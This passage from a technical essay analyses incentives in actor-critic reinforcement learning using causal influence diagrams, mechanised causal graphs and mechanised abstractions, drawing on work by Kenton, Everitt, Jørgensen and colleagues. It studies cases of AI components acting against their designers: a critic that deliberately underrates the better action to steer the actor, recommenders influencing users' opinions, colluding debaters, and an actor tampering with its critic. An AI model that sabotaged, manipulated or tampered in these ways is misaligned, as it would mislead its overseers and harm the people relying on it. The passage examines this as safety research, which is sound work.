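| Critic | W = −(R − Y)^2 | Estimate 0.6: −0.24; estimate 0.8: −0.28 | 0.6 |
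| Critic | W = −(R + 0.2 − Y)^2 | Estimate 0.6: −0.28; estimate 0.8: −0.24 | 0.8 |
| Critic, cut off | Y is always 0.5; W = −(R − Y)^2 | −0.25 for both estimates | No difference |
| Critic, cut off | Y is always 0.5; W = −(R + 0.2 − Y)^2 | −0.33 for both estimates | No difference |

Reversing Y makes the actor switch actions, so there is an arrow ~Y → ~A. This arrow meets the first condition for a terminal edge if the actor still responds to the reversal when Y has no effects. The condition holds because the only direct effect of Y is W, and removing W's dependence on Y leaves the actor's rows in the table unchanged.

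For the second condition, the experimenter cuts the action off from its direct effects, S and Y. Because Y is cut off, the experimenter can vary ~Y only between formulas that ignore the action, such as "always 0.6" and "always −0.6". Both actions then give the same utility. An actor that breaks ties consistently doesn't change its rule, so ~Y → ~A is a terminal edge.

The critic's case is simpler because W has no effects to cut. Shifting the target moves the best estimate for action 1 from 0.6 to 0.8, and this response disappears once Y no longer depends on the critic's estimates. So ~W → ~Q is also a terminal edge.

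None of the other arrows qualifies. For example, the critic adapts to ~S only because the state affects the reward, and it stops adapting if that dependence is removed. Likewise, the actor stops adapting to ~Q if Y no longer depends on the estimates.

The two terminal edges have no variable in common, so Algorithm 2 returns two agents. The actor has the decision A and the utility Y, and the critic has the decision Q and the utility W. The algorithm labels the reward a chance node, which means neither agent values it for its own sake. The result matches the game graph that Kenton and colleagues take as the true one.

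### The error in the diagram

The test shows that A should not be a chance node, as it is in the one-agent diagram. In a causal influence diagram, the agent chooses its decision rule while the rules of all the chance nodes stay the same. If A were a chance node, the actor would therefore keep taking action 1 whatever estimates the critic learned to output. The experiment with (0.7, 0.6) contradicts this. The critic's rule affects the reward along the route ~Q → ~A → A → S → R, but a diagram of object-level variables omits the first step because it links two mechanism variables.

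In their forum post, Kenton and colleagues describe the mistake as failing to model A as a decision and Y as its utility. With the mistake corrected, the diagram has two agents and the single-agent criterion no longer applies. This answers half of the objection. It removes the false assurance that the system has no incentive to influence its reward, but it doesn't show that there is one. Kenton and colleagues say that this would take a new concept of incentives for several agents, which should capture the influence that the actor and the critic exert jointly. (They also offer a coarser diagram with a single agent, in which the expected incentive does appear.)

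Their diagnosis also depends on the actor being an agent, which it is in their example because they model it as maximising Y. Suppose engineers replaced it with a device that looks up the critic's current estimates before a series of runs and then always takes the action with the higher estimate. This device responds to ~Q, but if the experimenter reversed the sign of Y, it would still take the action with the higher estimate, even though that action now gives the lower value of Y. It would also keep following the critic's estimates if its output had no effects. The device therefore has no incoming terminal edges, so the test classifies it as a chance node, and the two algorithms would return the diagram with one agent.

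The equations of Jørgensen and colleagues fit both an actor that maximises Y and a device that copies the critic. They set ~A to action 1 if action 1's estimate is at least as high as action 0's, and to action 0 otherwise, and they allow only one formula for Y. Under that formula the two behave identically, so only a change to Y can tell them apart. If the actor learns, this means changing the rating it trains on and letting it train again.

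Yet replacing the actor with the device doesn't make the finding of no incentive more believable. If action 0 became the better one, the critic would still update its estimates and the device would still switch. Classifying every node correctly is therefore not enough, because the diagram would still not show this dependence.

### When an incentive diagram is reliable

Kenton and colleagues give a general rule that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism variable other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. The diagram with one agent breaks this rule for both the learning actor and the copying device, because it treats A as a non-decision while ~A has an incoming arrow from ~Q.

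They arrive at the rule through a different example, the system that recommends posts to a user. Everitt and colleagues had proposed removing its incentive to manipulate the user's opinions by basing its utility on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of on actual clicks. The opinions the user forms after seeing a post then have no path to the utility, so by the criterion, the system has no incentive to influence them.

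Whether this works depends on how the engineers train the model of the user. They might, as is common, train it on records of past clicks, which already reflect how posts change people's opinions. If users began to react to posts differently, the new records would lead to a different model and different predictions, and the recommender would learn a different rule. The mechanised causal graph then contains the chain ~H → ~U → ~D, where H is the user's opinions after the post, U is the predicted clicks and D is the recommendation. The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how its posts influence the user.

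Everitt and colleagues had seen part of the danger. They warned that the predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and they suggested training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. But the same influence diagram fits both ways of training, so it can't show which one the engineers used, even though one may be safe and the other may not be. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on several studies that apply it. Everitt is an author of both papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work.

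The arrow ~H → ~U is not a terminal edge. It fails the second condition because U has no effects to cut off, so ~U keeps responding to ~H. The recommender therefore satisfies the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, and the two algorithms can recover its game graph correctly. The reliability rule is stricter than that assumption because it excludes every arrow into a non-decision mechanism, terminal or not.

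The rule is stricter because a game graph cannot record such arrows. Kenton and colleagues prove that a modeller can convert a mechanised causal graph into a game graph and back without losing anything, provided that every mechanism variable with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. In the recommender's graph, ~U has an incoming arrow but no incoming terminal edge, so the game graph would leave out the arrow and converting back would not restore it.

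Satisfying the rule doesn't guarantee an answer. The game graph with two agents satisfies it, because all the arrows between mechanisms end at ~A or ~Q, which are both decision rules. But the path criterion covers only one decision. Kenton and colleagues suggest that incentive analysis might be extended to cases where mechanisms depend on one another, and they leave this for future work.

### Why modellers expect mechanisms to be independent

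Modellers seldom look for arrows between mechanisms because many assume the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, there are no such arrows, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. For example, knowing the physical law that relates altitude to temperature doesn't help anyone guess how mountainous a country is.

The actor and the critic violate both parts of the principle. The arrow ~S → ~Q alone violates the first. They violate the second because an observer who knows only that the trained actor always takes action 1 can infer that the critic rates action 1 at least as highly as action 0. If the critic is accurate about both actions, the observer can also infer that action 1 earns at least as much reward on average. These inferences are possible because training fitted the actor's rule to the critic's estimates and those estimates to the environment.

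Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for every decision rule and for every mechanism that is relevant to some agent's choice of rule. For example, it fails for ~S, an ordinary fact about the environment that nothing else in the model affects, because changing ~S changes ~Q. They expect such failures in data about societies and in data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. These failures matter beyond incentive analysis because many machine-learning methods rely on the principle, including some that infer causal graphs from data. Kenton and colleagues hope that researchers can use Algorithm 1 to identify the arrows that break the principle, and then apply these methods only where it holds.

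The reliability rule requires less than full independence. It allows ~S to influence ~Q, because ~Q is a decision rule. A modeller can often assume the rule holds for an environment without agents, but has to check it for a component that training has shaped, like the actor.

### Adding an arrow from the critic to the actor

A modeller could keep the critic as the only agent and still satisfy the rule by adding an ordinary arrow, Q → A, and giving the actor the constant rule "take the action with the higher estimate". The actor's rule doesn't change when the critic's estimates do, so ~A no longer has incoming arrows. The diagram now has a path Q → A → S → R → W, and the criterion now admits an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward, which is the answer people expected.

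The reason is wrong. This critic can choose the action through its estimates, even though its utility is still its accuracy. If it outputs the true values, (0.1, 0.6), the actor takes action 1 and the critic's expected utility is −0.24. If it outputs (0.1, 0), the actor takes action 0 and the critic's expected utility rises to −0.09. Its estimate for action 0 is correct, and its false estimate for action 1 doesn't lower its utility because the actor doesn't take that action. The critic therefore does best by underrating the better action, which reduces the system's expected reward from 0.6 to 0.1.

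The critic does have an incentive on the reward in this diagram. Suppose the critic outputs (0.1, 0), but the reward takes the value it would have had under (0.1, 0.6), where the actor takes action 1. The critic's estimate of 0.1 is then far too low on average, and its expected utility is −0.49 instead of −0.09. This satisfies the definition, which requires only that the two expected utilities differ, regardless of which is higher.

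In this example, the critic would steer the actor towards the action whose reward is easiest to predict. If an action earns a reward with probability p, the critic's best expected utility for that action is −p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is one half and rises as p approaches 0 or 1. If action 1 led to state 1 with probability 0.95, the critic's best expected utility for it would be about −0.05, and the critic would steer the actor towards the better action by coincidence. An action that never earned a reward would give the critic its maximum utility of 0.

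The added arrow also changes what the model predicts. If someone replaced the estimates with (0.7, 0.6) in a single run, the actor in the original model would still take action 1, because its rule would not have had time to adapt. In the new diagram, the actor would switch immediately. The new diagram also predicts that a trained critic will underrate action 1 on purpose. In the game with two agents, the same estimates can persist if the actor never tries action 1, but a critic that plays a best response doesn't choose them to steer the actor, since that would take first-mover reasoning. A diagram in which the system is trying to get a high reward needs an agent whose utility is the reward, but the critic's utility is accuracy.

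## Can the actor and the critic be treated as one agent?

Kenton and colleagues offered a coarser diagram of the actor-critic system that keeps three of the six variables, A → S → R. It has a single agent, with the action as the decision and the reward as the utility. They called it an accurate, less detailed description of the same system, without proving it. Jørgensen and colleagues define what makes a coarse model faithful to a detailed one, and they prove that the one-agent diagram is faithful if the critic is accurate about every action. The result can fail when the critic is accurate only about the action the actor takes.

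Jørgensen and colleagues use a behavioural standard, under which a group counts as a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Much of the philosophical work on group agency instead requires the members to share intentions or to model one another's minds. The actor and the critic can meet the behavioural standard even though neither has the reward as its utility.

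### Agents relative to a utility

The test in *Discovering Agents* finds decisions and utilities by experiment, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues start from a proposed utility and check whether a mechanism variable responds to it rationally. They use a rationality relation, adapted from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, which lists the acceptable decision rules for each context, meaning each setting of all the other mechanism variables. Under best response, these are the rules with the highest expected utility in that context. Other relations can describe agents with limited rationality, or agents that anticipate how others will adapt.

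A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility, if it takes an acceptable value in every context. In the detailed model of the actor-critic system, ~A is a best-response agent with utility Y because it selects the action with the higher estimate in every context.

The utility here is a function of the object-level variables and needs no node of its own. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this choice with an example of two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If each agent had a separate utility node, the two would always move in opposite directions, and the link between them would be logical, not causal. In the coarse model of the actor-critic system, the agent's utility is the value of R.

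A constant utility makes every mechanism variable an agent in this sense. For a non-trivial agent, the probabilities of its object-level variable, given that variable's parents, must also differ between at least two contexts. The actor meets this condition because it switches actions when the estimates change. The state's mechanism, ~S, does not meet it, because nothing else in the model affects ~S.

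The extra condition still admits variables that nobody would call agents. For example, if heat from the device that places the cheese melts the mouse's ice, the ice responds to another mechanism. It is then a non-trivial agent under a constant utility, although the second condition for a terminal edge excludes it. The particular utility is therefore the informative part of the actor-critic system. The claim to prove is that the action adapts to changes in the world as a best response to the reward.

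### When a coarse model is faithful

To compare two models, a modeller first has to specify how one translates into the other. The translation has three parts:

- The variable alignment assigns to each coarse variable a group of one or more detailed variables. The groups can't overlap, but some detailed variables may belong to no group.
- The value mappings translate the values of each group into a value of the coarse variable.
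- The intervention mappings translate settings of the mechanism variables in each group into a setting of the coarse mechanism variable. They need not cover every setting.

The coarse model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if both give the same predictions under every translated intervention. For each such intervention i, this requires

translated outcomes of the detailed model under i = outcomes of the coarse model under the translation of i.

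The condition must also hold when nobody intervenes. "Outcomes" here means a set of probability distributions, one for each solution of the equations between mechanism variables. A game with two equilibria can therefore have two distributions, and a coarse model that reproduces only one of them fails the condition.

A strong mechanised abstraction also requires every setting of a coarse mechanism variable to be the translation of some setting in the detailed model. Otherwise the coarse model could contain interventions that nobody could carry out on the real system.

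Jørgensen and colleagues put no other restrictions on the intervention mappings because they think any further ones should depend on the application. An abstraction can therefore be faithful, even in the strong sense, while making no prediction about an intervention that matters.

### The construction for the actor and the critic

Write ~S as (s0, s1) and ~R as (r0, r1). In the detailed model, the critic is accurate about both actions, so ~Q has these entries:

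- (1 − s0) × r0 + s0 × r1 for action 0
- (1 − s1) × r0 + s1 × r1 for action 1

The actor's rule, ~A, selects the action with the higher entry, or action 1 if they are equal.

The coarse model keeps A, S and R and leaves out Q, Y and W. Its ~S and ~R are the same pairs of probabilities as before. Its ~A compares the two expected rewards directly and selects the action with the higher one, or action 1 if they are equal. All the mappings leave values unchanged, so action 1 stays action 1 and the pair (0.1, 0.6) stays (0.1, 0.6).

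Proposition 17 states that this coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one, and that its ~A is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward. The proof has three steps.

1. The kept mechanism variables have the same possible settings in both models, and the mappings don't change them. Every coarse setting is therefore the translation of a detailed one, as the strong version requires.
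2. Substituting the equation for ~Q into the equation for ~A gives exactly the coarse equation for ~A. The detailed model has no loop between mechanisms, so each model has one solution under any translated intervention, and the two solutions agree on the action, the state and the reward.
3. The coarse ~A selects an action with the highest expected reward whatever the settings of ~S and ~R. This is the definition of a best response to R.

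The table follows the second step through the running example, which starts from ~S = (0.1, 0.6) and ~R = (0, 1).

| Lasting change | Critic's estimates in the detailed model | Actor's action | Action in the coarse model | Expected reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| ~S becomes (0.7, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| ~R becomes (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
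| Both changes together | (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| ~A set to action 0 | (0.1, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The action changes between rows without anyone setting it, so the coarse agent is also non-trivial.

The coarse decision in this construction corresponds to the actor's action alone, not to a merger of actor and critic. The critic enters only through the equation for ~A. The two components also don't both have to be agents in the sense of *Discovering Agents*. The device from the previous section, which always takes the action that the critic rates higher, satisfies the same equations as the learning actor. With an accurate critic, it forms the same reward-maximising agent, even though the terminal-edge test classifies the device as a chance node. This is because the coarse model depends on the whole chain from ~S and ~R to the action, and the critic alone can make that chain adaptive.

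### Merging parts that don't adapt

Safety researchers will also want to know when simple components can't add up to an agent. Proposition 16 is a first result on this question. It concerns coarse variables built from parts with independent mechanisms, meaning parts whose mechanism variables stay at one value whatever the other mechanisms are.

The proposition states that the mechanism of a coarse variable X in a strong mechanised abstraction is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. First, different values of the detailed variables behind X's parents must translate into different coarse values, so that the translation loses no information about X's direct causes. Second, every detailed variable grouped into X must have an independent mechanism.

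Its proof compares any two contexts in the coarse model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context comes from some intervention in the detailed model. Neither intervention affects the mechanisms of the variables grouped into X, so those variables depend on their causes in the same way under both. By the first condition, X must then depend on its parents in the same way in both contexts of the coarse model. Since this holds for any two contexts, X's mechanism never adapts.

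In the actor-critic system, the proposition correctly rules out the state as an agent. It doesn't apply to the action, because ~A responds to ~Q and so isn't independent.

But the proof relies on a condition that the proposition leaves out. A variation on the copying device, which is not in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper, gives a counterexample. In this variation, the device reads the critic's estimates during each run, so there is an ordinary arrow Q → A, and its rule is always "take the action with the higher estimate". The critic is accurate about both actions by construction. The device's mechanism is now independent. The coarse model leaves out Q, as before, and we translate only the rules "always take action 0" and "always take action 1", which is enough for the strong version. The action has no parents in the coarse model, so the first condition holds automatically.

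Both conditions hold, and the coarse model is the same faithful one as before. But its ~A is a non-trivial agent, because the action changes from 1 to 0 when ~S becomes (0.7, 0.6). The proof fails because the coarse model omits Q, a direct cause of A, and the critic's rule adapts to ~S. The proposition therefore also requires the coarse model to include all the direct causes of the variables it merges. Otherwise, the omitted variables can include an adaptive part, as they do here with the critic.

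Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could provide assurance about AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method can fail if the debaters collude, which would make them a collective agent with a goal other than truthful argument. Proposition 16 alone is too narrow to rule out such an agent. If training adapts each debater to its opponent or to the judge, their mechanisms aren't independent, and the second condition fails.

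### A critic that is accurate about one action

Proposition 17 assumes a critic that is accurate about every action, but W rewards accuracy only on the action taken. Jørgensen and colleagues don't examine their abstraction without this assumption, so the following check applies their definitions to the running example.

As the first section showed, if the critic merely plays a best response to W, the detailed model has a Nash equilibrium at Q = (0.1, 0) as well as the one at Q = (0.1, 0.6). The first has action 0 and an expected reward of 0.1, and the second has action 1 and an expected reward of 0.6.

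The coarse model has only one solution, action 1 with an expected reward of 0.6. Its predictions therefore differ from the detailed model's even without interventions, so it isn't a mechanised abstraction. It also mispredicts the system's behaviour in the low-reward equilibrium, because an agent that maximised reward would switch to action 1.

A technical choice hides this in the published construction. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a rationality relation can leave several decision rules open in the same context. Jørgensen and colleagues instead give every mechanism variable a function that selects exactly one value. A critic that plays a best response to W then needs some default estimate for the action that the actor doesn't take, and the number of solutions depends on the default:

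- With a default of 0, both actions are stable. If the actor takes action 0, the estimates are (0.1, 0), and if it takes action 1, they are (0, 0.6).
- With a default of 0.3, only action 1 is stable. If the actor takes action 0, the estimates are (0.1, 0.3), and the actor switches.
- With a default of 1, neither action is stable, because the actor always prefers the action it isn't taking.

An abstraction must also hold after interventions, which rules out the middle case as a repair. If ~S becomes (0.7, 0.6), a default of 0.3 makes both actions stable again, with estimates of (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.6). The same happens with any default below 1 when both actions earn more than the default on average. No fixed default makes the one-agent model valid for all settings of ~S and ~R, so the proof needs the assumption that the estimates are accurate for both actions.

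Low-reward equilibria don't always appear when the critic's score depends only on the current action. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) studies a one-step problem with this kind of score. The actor selects a number θ between −1 and 1, the reward is −θ²/5, and the critic's estimate is w × θ, where w is the only number it can adjust. The equilibrium found in the paper is θ = 0 and w = 0, which gives the highest possible reward. This critic has no separate estimate for an untried action, because changing w changes its estimates for every action except θ = 0. In the two-action example the estimates are independent, so nothing corrects the estimate for the action the actor doesn't take.

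### A corrupted critic

The coarse model also has no variable for the critic's estimates, so the translation does not cover any intervention on ~Q alone. This second gap remains even if the critic is normally accurate.

Suppose someone permanently sets the critic's estimates to (0.7, 0.6) while the true expected rewards are still 0.1 and 0.6. The actor then takes action 0, and the expected reward falls to 0.1. The coarse model has no counterpart to this change, so it would still predict action 1 with an expected reward of 0.6. This mismatch is consistent with Proposition 17, because a mechanised abstraction has to match the detailed model only under translated interventions.

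Grouping Q with A in the coarse decision wouldn't solve the problem. An intervention mapping takes a setting of all the mechanisms in a group, so it could translate a joint change to the actor and the critic but not a change to the critic alone. The detailed model has a similar limit, since it doesn't allow changes to the formulas for Y and W, such as the sign reversal in the previous section.

The one-agent model therefore describes the system while its critic works. The detailed model is needed to know what happens when the critic fails or someone tampers with it.

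### Two agents with the same utility

The low-reward equilibrium is a coordination failure, which can occur even between agents that want the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Since they have the same utility, it seems natural to replace them with one agent who makes both choices.

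This replacement fails when each agent plays a best response to the other. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2, so the detailed model has two solutions without randomisation. The coarse model has only one, because a merged agent would choose (1, 1).

Algorithm 2 in *Discovering Agents* would assign the actor's and the critic's decisions to one agent, as it does with the decisions in the assistance game, because terminal edges connect both to the same utility. A shared utility is enough for that algorithm, but a mechanised abstraction also requires the agents to coordinate.

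First-mover reasoning can provide the coordination. It requires each agent to have beliefs about which other variables are agents and what their utilities are, and to assume that those agents will play best responses. In the example, each agent expects the other to match its choice, so it expects a payoff of 1 from choosing 0 and 2 from choosing 1, and both choose 1. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the merged model is now a strong mechanised abstraction and that the pair can count as one best-response agent.

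That conclusion needs some care with ties. The strong version covers every possible payoff table, including one that pays 1 when the choices differ and 0 when they match. Each agent then sees nothing to prefer between 0 and 1. If both break the tie by choosing 0, they get nothing, which a merged agent would never accept. The merger works only if the agents break ties in a coordinated way, for example by agreeing in advance on one of the best pairs and each playing their part in it. (This qualification is not in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper.)

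### First-mover reasoning by the actor or the critic

The same change of rationality can also fix the one-agent model of the actor-critic system, though this calculation again goes beyond the published one. Suppose the critic plays a best response to W, and the actor moves first, expecting this. If the actor takes action 0, the critic will learn to rate that action at 0.1. If it takes action 1, the critic will learn to rate it at 0.6. The actor therefore takes action 1, whatever the critic currently outputs, and the low-reward equilibrium disappears. This works for any ~S and ~R, because a critic that plays a best response always rates the action taken at its true expected reward, so maximising the eventual rating is the same as maximising the expected reward.

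If the critic is the first mover, it does best by underrating action 1 so that the actor takes action 0, as in the diagram with the added arrow from Q to A. The expected reward stays at 0.1, and the one-agent model wrongly predicts action 1. Whether the two components together act as a reward maximiser therefore depends on which one is the first mover.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower plays a best response. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compare two ways of updating an actor. A policy gradient update moves the actor in the direction that most increases the true expected reward, while an ordinary actor-critic update holds the critic fixed and moves the actor in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate. The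 two objectives differ by the critic's error, averaged over the states and actions that the actor's policy produces.

The running example shows how the updates can conflict. Suppose the actor takes action 1 with probability t, and the critic is stuck at (0.1, 0). The true expected reward is 0.1 + 0.5t, which has slope 0.5 in t. The actor's utility is 0.1 × (1 − t), which has slope −0.1. The average error is 0.6t, and its slope of 0.6 is the difference between the other two. At t = 0 the average error is zero, so the critic appears accurate on everything the actor does, but the actor's update still points away from the better action.

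Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an actor in the role of leader updates along the true policy gradient. Its update includes an extra term for how the critic would respond to a change in the actor. Zheng and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, describe these assumptions as strong. One is that the critic stores its estimates directly instead of computing them from the shared parameters of a neural network. Zheng and colleagues also allow the critic to lead, and explain that the proper choice of leader depends on the two objectives.

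The theorem supports the idea that first-mover reasoning brings an actor closer to maximising reward. But the theorem is about the direction of an update, while a mechanised abstraction compares the solutions that two models reach. An actor can follow the true gradient at every step and still settle on a policy that is only locally optimal, which would make the one-agent model wrong again.

### Degrees of collective agency

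Few real groups will meet the standard of exact agreement under every translated intervention, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a model with collective agents predicts a group's behaviour. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but all suffer from the world's total pollution.

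In the detailed model, every citizen is a player and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The coarse model has five agents, one per country, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. The interventions reduce how much citizens benefit from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learns to translate each change in the citizens' preferences into a change in their country's preferences. The researchers train it on 1,000 interventions and test it on 500 others. The baseline predicts the pollution levels that would have occurred without the intervention.

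| Voting rule | How it works | Error of the coarse model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country maximises its citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | The country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides for the country | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

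The errors are average absolute differences between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. Treating a country as an agent works well under the first two rules but does worse than the baseline under the third. The same citizens can therefore form something close to a collective agent or nothing like one, depending on the institution that combines their choices.

The percentages reflect error in the learned translation as well as how closely the countries behave like agents. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the citizens' utilities add up to a country utility of exactly the assumed form, so the coarse model is an exact abstraction and the error of 0.062 must come from the translation. For the median vote, the researchers had no proof of an abstraction, so the low error is evidence that the countries behave roughly like agents.

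The result for the random dictator is harder to interpret. The outcome depends on which citizen is drawn, so a single prediction for each intervention can't account for the different possible outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the large error to the difficulty of learning a translation for this rule. A model that included the draw might do better, since each dictator is an agent with a definite utility. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept, and its scores depend on the interventions they sampled and the form of utility they assumed.

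A graded measure could also be useful for the actor and the critic. If some training runs ended with action 1 and others got stuck on action 0, the one-agent model would predict the first group correctly and the second incorrectly. Its average error would depend on how often training reaches each equilibrium, which the equilibrium models here don't determine.

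## How do the incentive conclusions change with the model?

An analyst can draw the actor-critic system with the critic as the only agent, the actor as the only agent, both as agents, or a single coarse agent. The table applies the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues to each model. Only the coarse model gives an instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. Even the correct game graph gives no such incentive if the analyst considers one agent at a time.

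| Model | Decision | Utility | Paths from decision to utility | Incentive on S | Incentive on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Q | W, the critic's accuracy | Q → Y → W | No | No |
| Actor as the only agent | A | Y, the critic's estimate for the action taken | A → Y | No | No |
| Two agents, each read alone | A for the actor, Q for the critic | Y for the actor, W for the critic | A → Y for the actor, Q → Y → W for the critic | No | No |
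| One coarse agent | A | R, the reward | A → S → R | Yes | Yes |

The running example confirms these results. Suppose the critic outputs (0.1, 0.6) and the actor takes action 1, so the actor's utility Y is 0.6. If the state or the reward took the value it would have had under action 0, Y would still be 0.6, because it depends only on the action and the estimates. For the coarse agent, the same substitution lowers the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.1.

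Only the coarse model both satisfies the reliability rule and has a single decision, so its incentive conclusions are the ones to trust, as long as the critic is accurate about every action.

### Why each agent alone has no incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if controlling the variable is useful to the agent and the agent's decision can affect it. Everitt and colleagues also treat usefulness separately, as value of control, which is positive if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing the variable's rule as well as its own decision rule.

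The reward has positive value of control for the critic. If the critic could make the reward always equal 1, it could output an estimate of 1 and raise its expected utility from −0.24 to 0. But the critic's estimates can't affect the reward when the actor's rule is held fixed. The actor can change the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.6, but its utility doesn't depend on the reward. Neither component therefore has the incentive on its own.

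One possible repair is to merge the two agents into one that chooses both the action and the estimates and receives the sum of their utilities, Y + W. The path A → S → R → W then runs from a decision to a utility of the same agent, so the criterion admits an incentive on both the state and the reward.

The pooled agent would behave differently from the real system. (This calculation and later ones using the running example are not in the published papers.) If it takes action 1 and estimates 0.6, its total is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it estimates 1 instead, its expected accuracy falls to −0.40 but its total rises to 0.60. Its best total with action 0 is 0.26. It therefore exaggerates its estimate for action 1, whereas the real critic gains nothing from a high estimate and reports 0.6. Pooling gives the expected verdict by assigning the agent a goal that neither component has.

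Kenton and colleagues require that a new incentive concept capture joint influence. The pooled agent shows that the concept should also predict how the pair behaves.

### What later work offers

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* provides a general framework for causal models with several agents, and Jørgensen and colleagues build on it. Their proof that the coarse model is faithful explains why the system seems to pursue reward, but it relies on leaving the critic out. The proof doesn't define an incentive for two agents that remain separate, so it doesn't apply when no faithful one-agent model exists.

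*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Intention and the instrumental control incentive can differ in a particular model, but they provably share graphical criteria. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility.

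This test again excludes the state and the reward when applied to the actor and the critic separately, because the actor's utility doesn't depend on them and the critic's decision can't affect them. Replacing incentives with intentions would therefore leave every "No" in the table unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues say that the work on causal definitions of intention does not formally consider collective agents. Of these proposals, only the coarse model produces the expected incentive.

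### Paths between mechanism variables

*Discovering Agents* contains another candidate for the missing concept, although Kenton and colleagues don't present it as one. They argue that a system is trying to influence a variable only if it would adapt to a change in how its actions affect that variable, which they call a "test for goal-directed influence". In the recommender example, they apply the test by looking for a directed path between mechanism variables that ends at the agent's decision rule.

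The actor-critic system has such a path, ~S → ~Q → ~A, and a similar one from ~R. This approach improves on the path criterion because it covers influence that passes through both components and doesn't require anyone to decide first which of them are agents. Both the learning actor and the device that copies the critic's preferred action would pass the test.

Besides a path between mechanism variables, the test needs an object-level path from the decision to the variable, such as A → S. If the mouse's diagram had a separate node for the location of the cheese, the mouse would adapt to where the cheese tends to be, so there would be an arrow from that node's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. But the mouse can't move the cheese, so there would be no object-level path from its decision to that node.

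The combined test still gives a doubtful answer for W, the critic's accuracy. The action affects W, and there is a path ~W → ~Q → ~A. For example, if W rewarded the critic for predicting 1 − R instead of R, the critic would learn the estimates (0.9, 0.4) and the actor would switch to action 0. By the combined test, the system uses its action to influence the critic's accuracy. But in the original model the actor takes action 1, which gives the critic an expected utility of −0.24, although action 0 would give −0.09. The actor adapts to the formula for W because that formula determines what the ratings measure, not because its action affects W.

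A path can also exist when the system doesn't adapt. In the low-reward equilibrium, the critic outputs (0.1, 0) and the actor takes action 0. If someone raised the probability that action 1 leads to state 1 from 0.6 to 0.9, the critic would receive no new outcomes and the actor would keep taking action 0. The arrows are still in the graph because the algorithm draws one whenever a response occurs under some setting of the other mechanisms.

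It is therefore safer to treat the path as a reason to run an experiment. An experimenter would change ~S, let both components learn, and check whether the action changed. A change would show that the system's behaviour depends on how its actions affect the state, but it would not show what goal the system is pursuing. Two variations on the running example show why the goal matters.

### A critic that steers the actor

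As the previous section showed, a critic that uses first-mover reasoning will report (0.1, 0) so that the actor takes action 0. The reward for that action is easier to predict because its variance is lower (0.09 against 0.24).

The models disagree about this risk:

- The coarse agent takes action 1 and earns an expected reward of 0.6, so its model contains no sign of sabotage.
- In the model with two agents that play best responses, the system may get stuck on action 0, but the critic isn't trying to keep it there.
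- With a first-mover critic, the system takes action 0 because the critic prefers it, and the expected reward is 0.1.

Observing the system take action 0 would rule out the coarse model but wouldn't distinguish a stuck system from a steered one, since the estimates could be (0.1, 0) in both. A lasting change to the environment would distinguish them. Suppose action 0 now leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. This makes its reward harder to predict, with a variance of 0.25. The table gives the action each system takes before and after the change, once learning has settled.

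| System | Action before | Action after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that maximises reward | 1 | 1 | Action 1 still has the higher expected reward, 0.6 against 0.5 |
| Best responses, stuck on action 0 | 0 | 0 | The critic updates its estimates to (0.5, 0), and the actor has no reason to switch |
| First-mover critic | 0 | 1 | Action 1 now has the lower variance, 0.24 against 0.25 |

The steered system abandons action 0 just after that action has improved. It adapts to ~S, so it passes the test based on mechanism paths. That result is correct because the system is exerting goal-directed influence over the state, but its goal is a predictable reward instead of a high one. Someone who took the path ~S → ~Q → ~A as evidence of reward-seeking would misjudge what the system would do next. Whether a critic learns to steer this way depends on the training algorithm.

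### An actor that tampers with the critic

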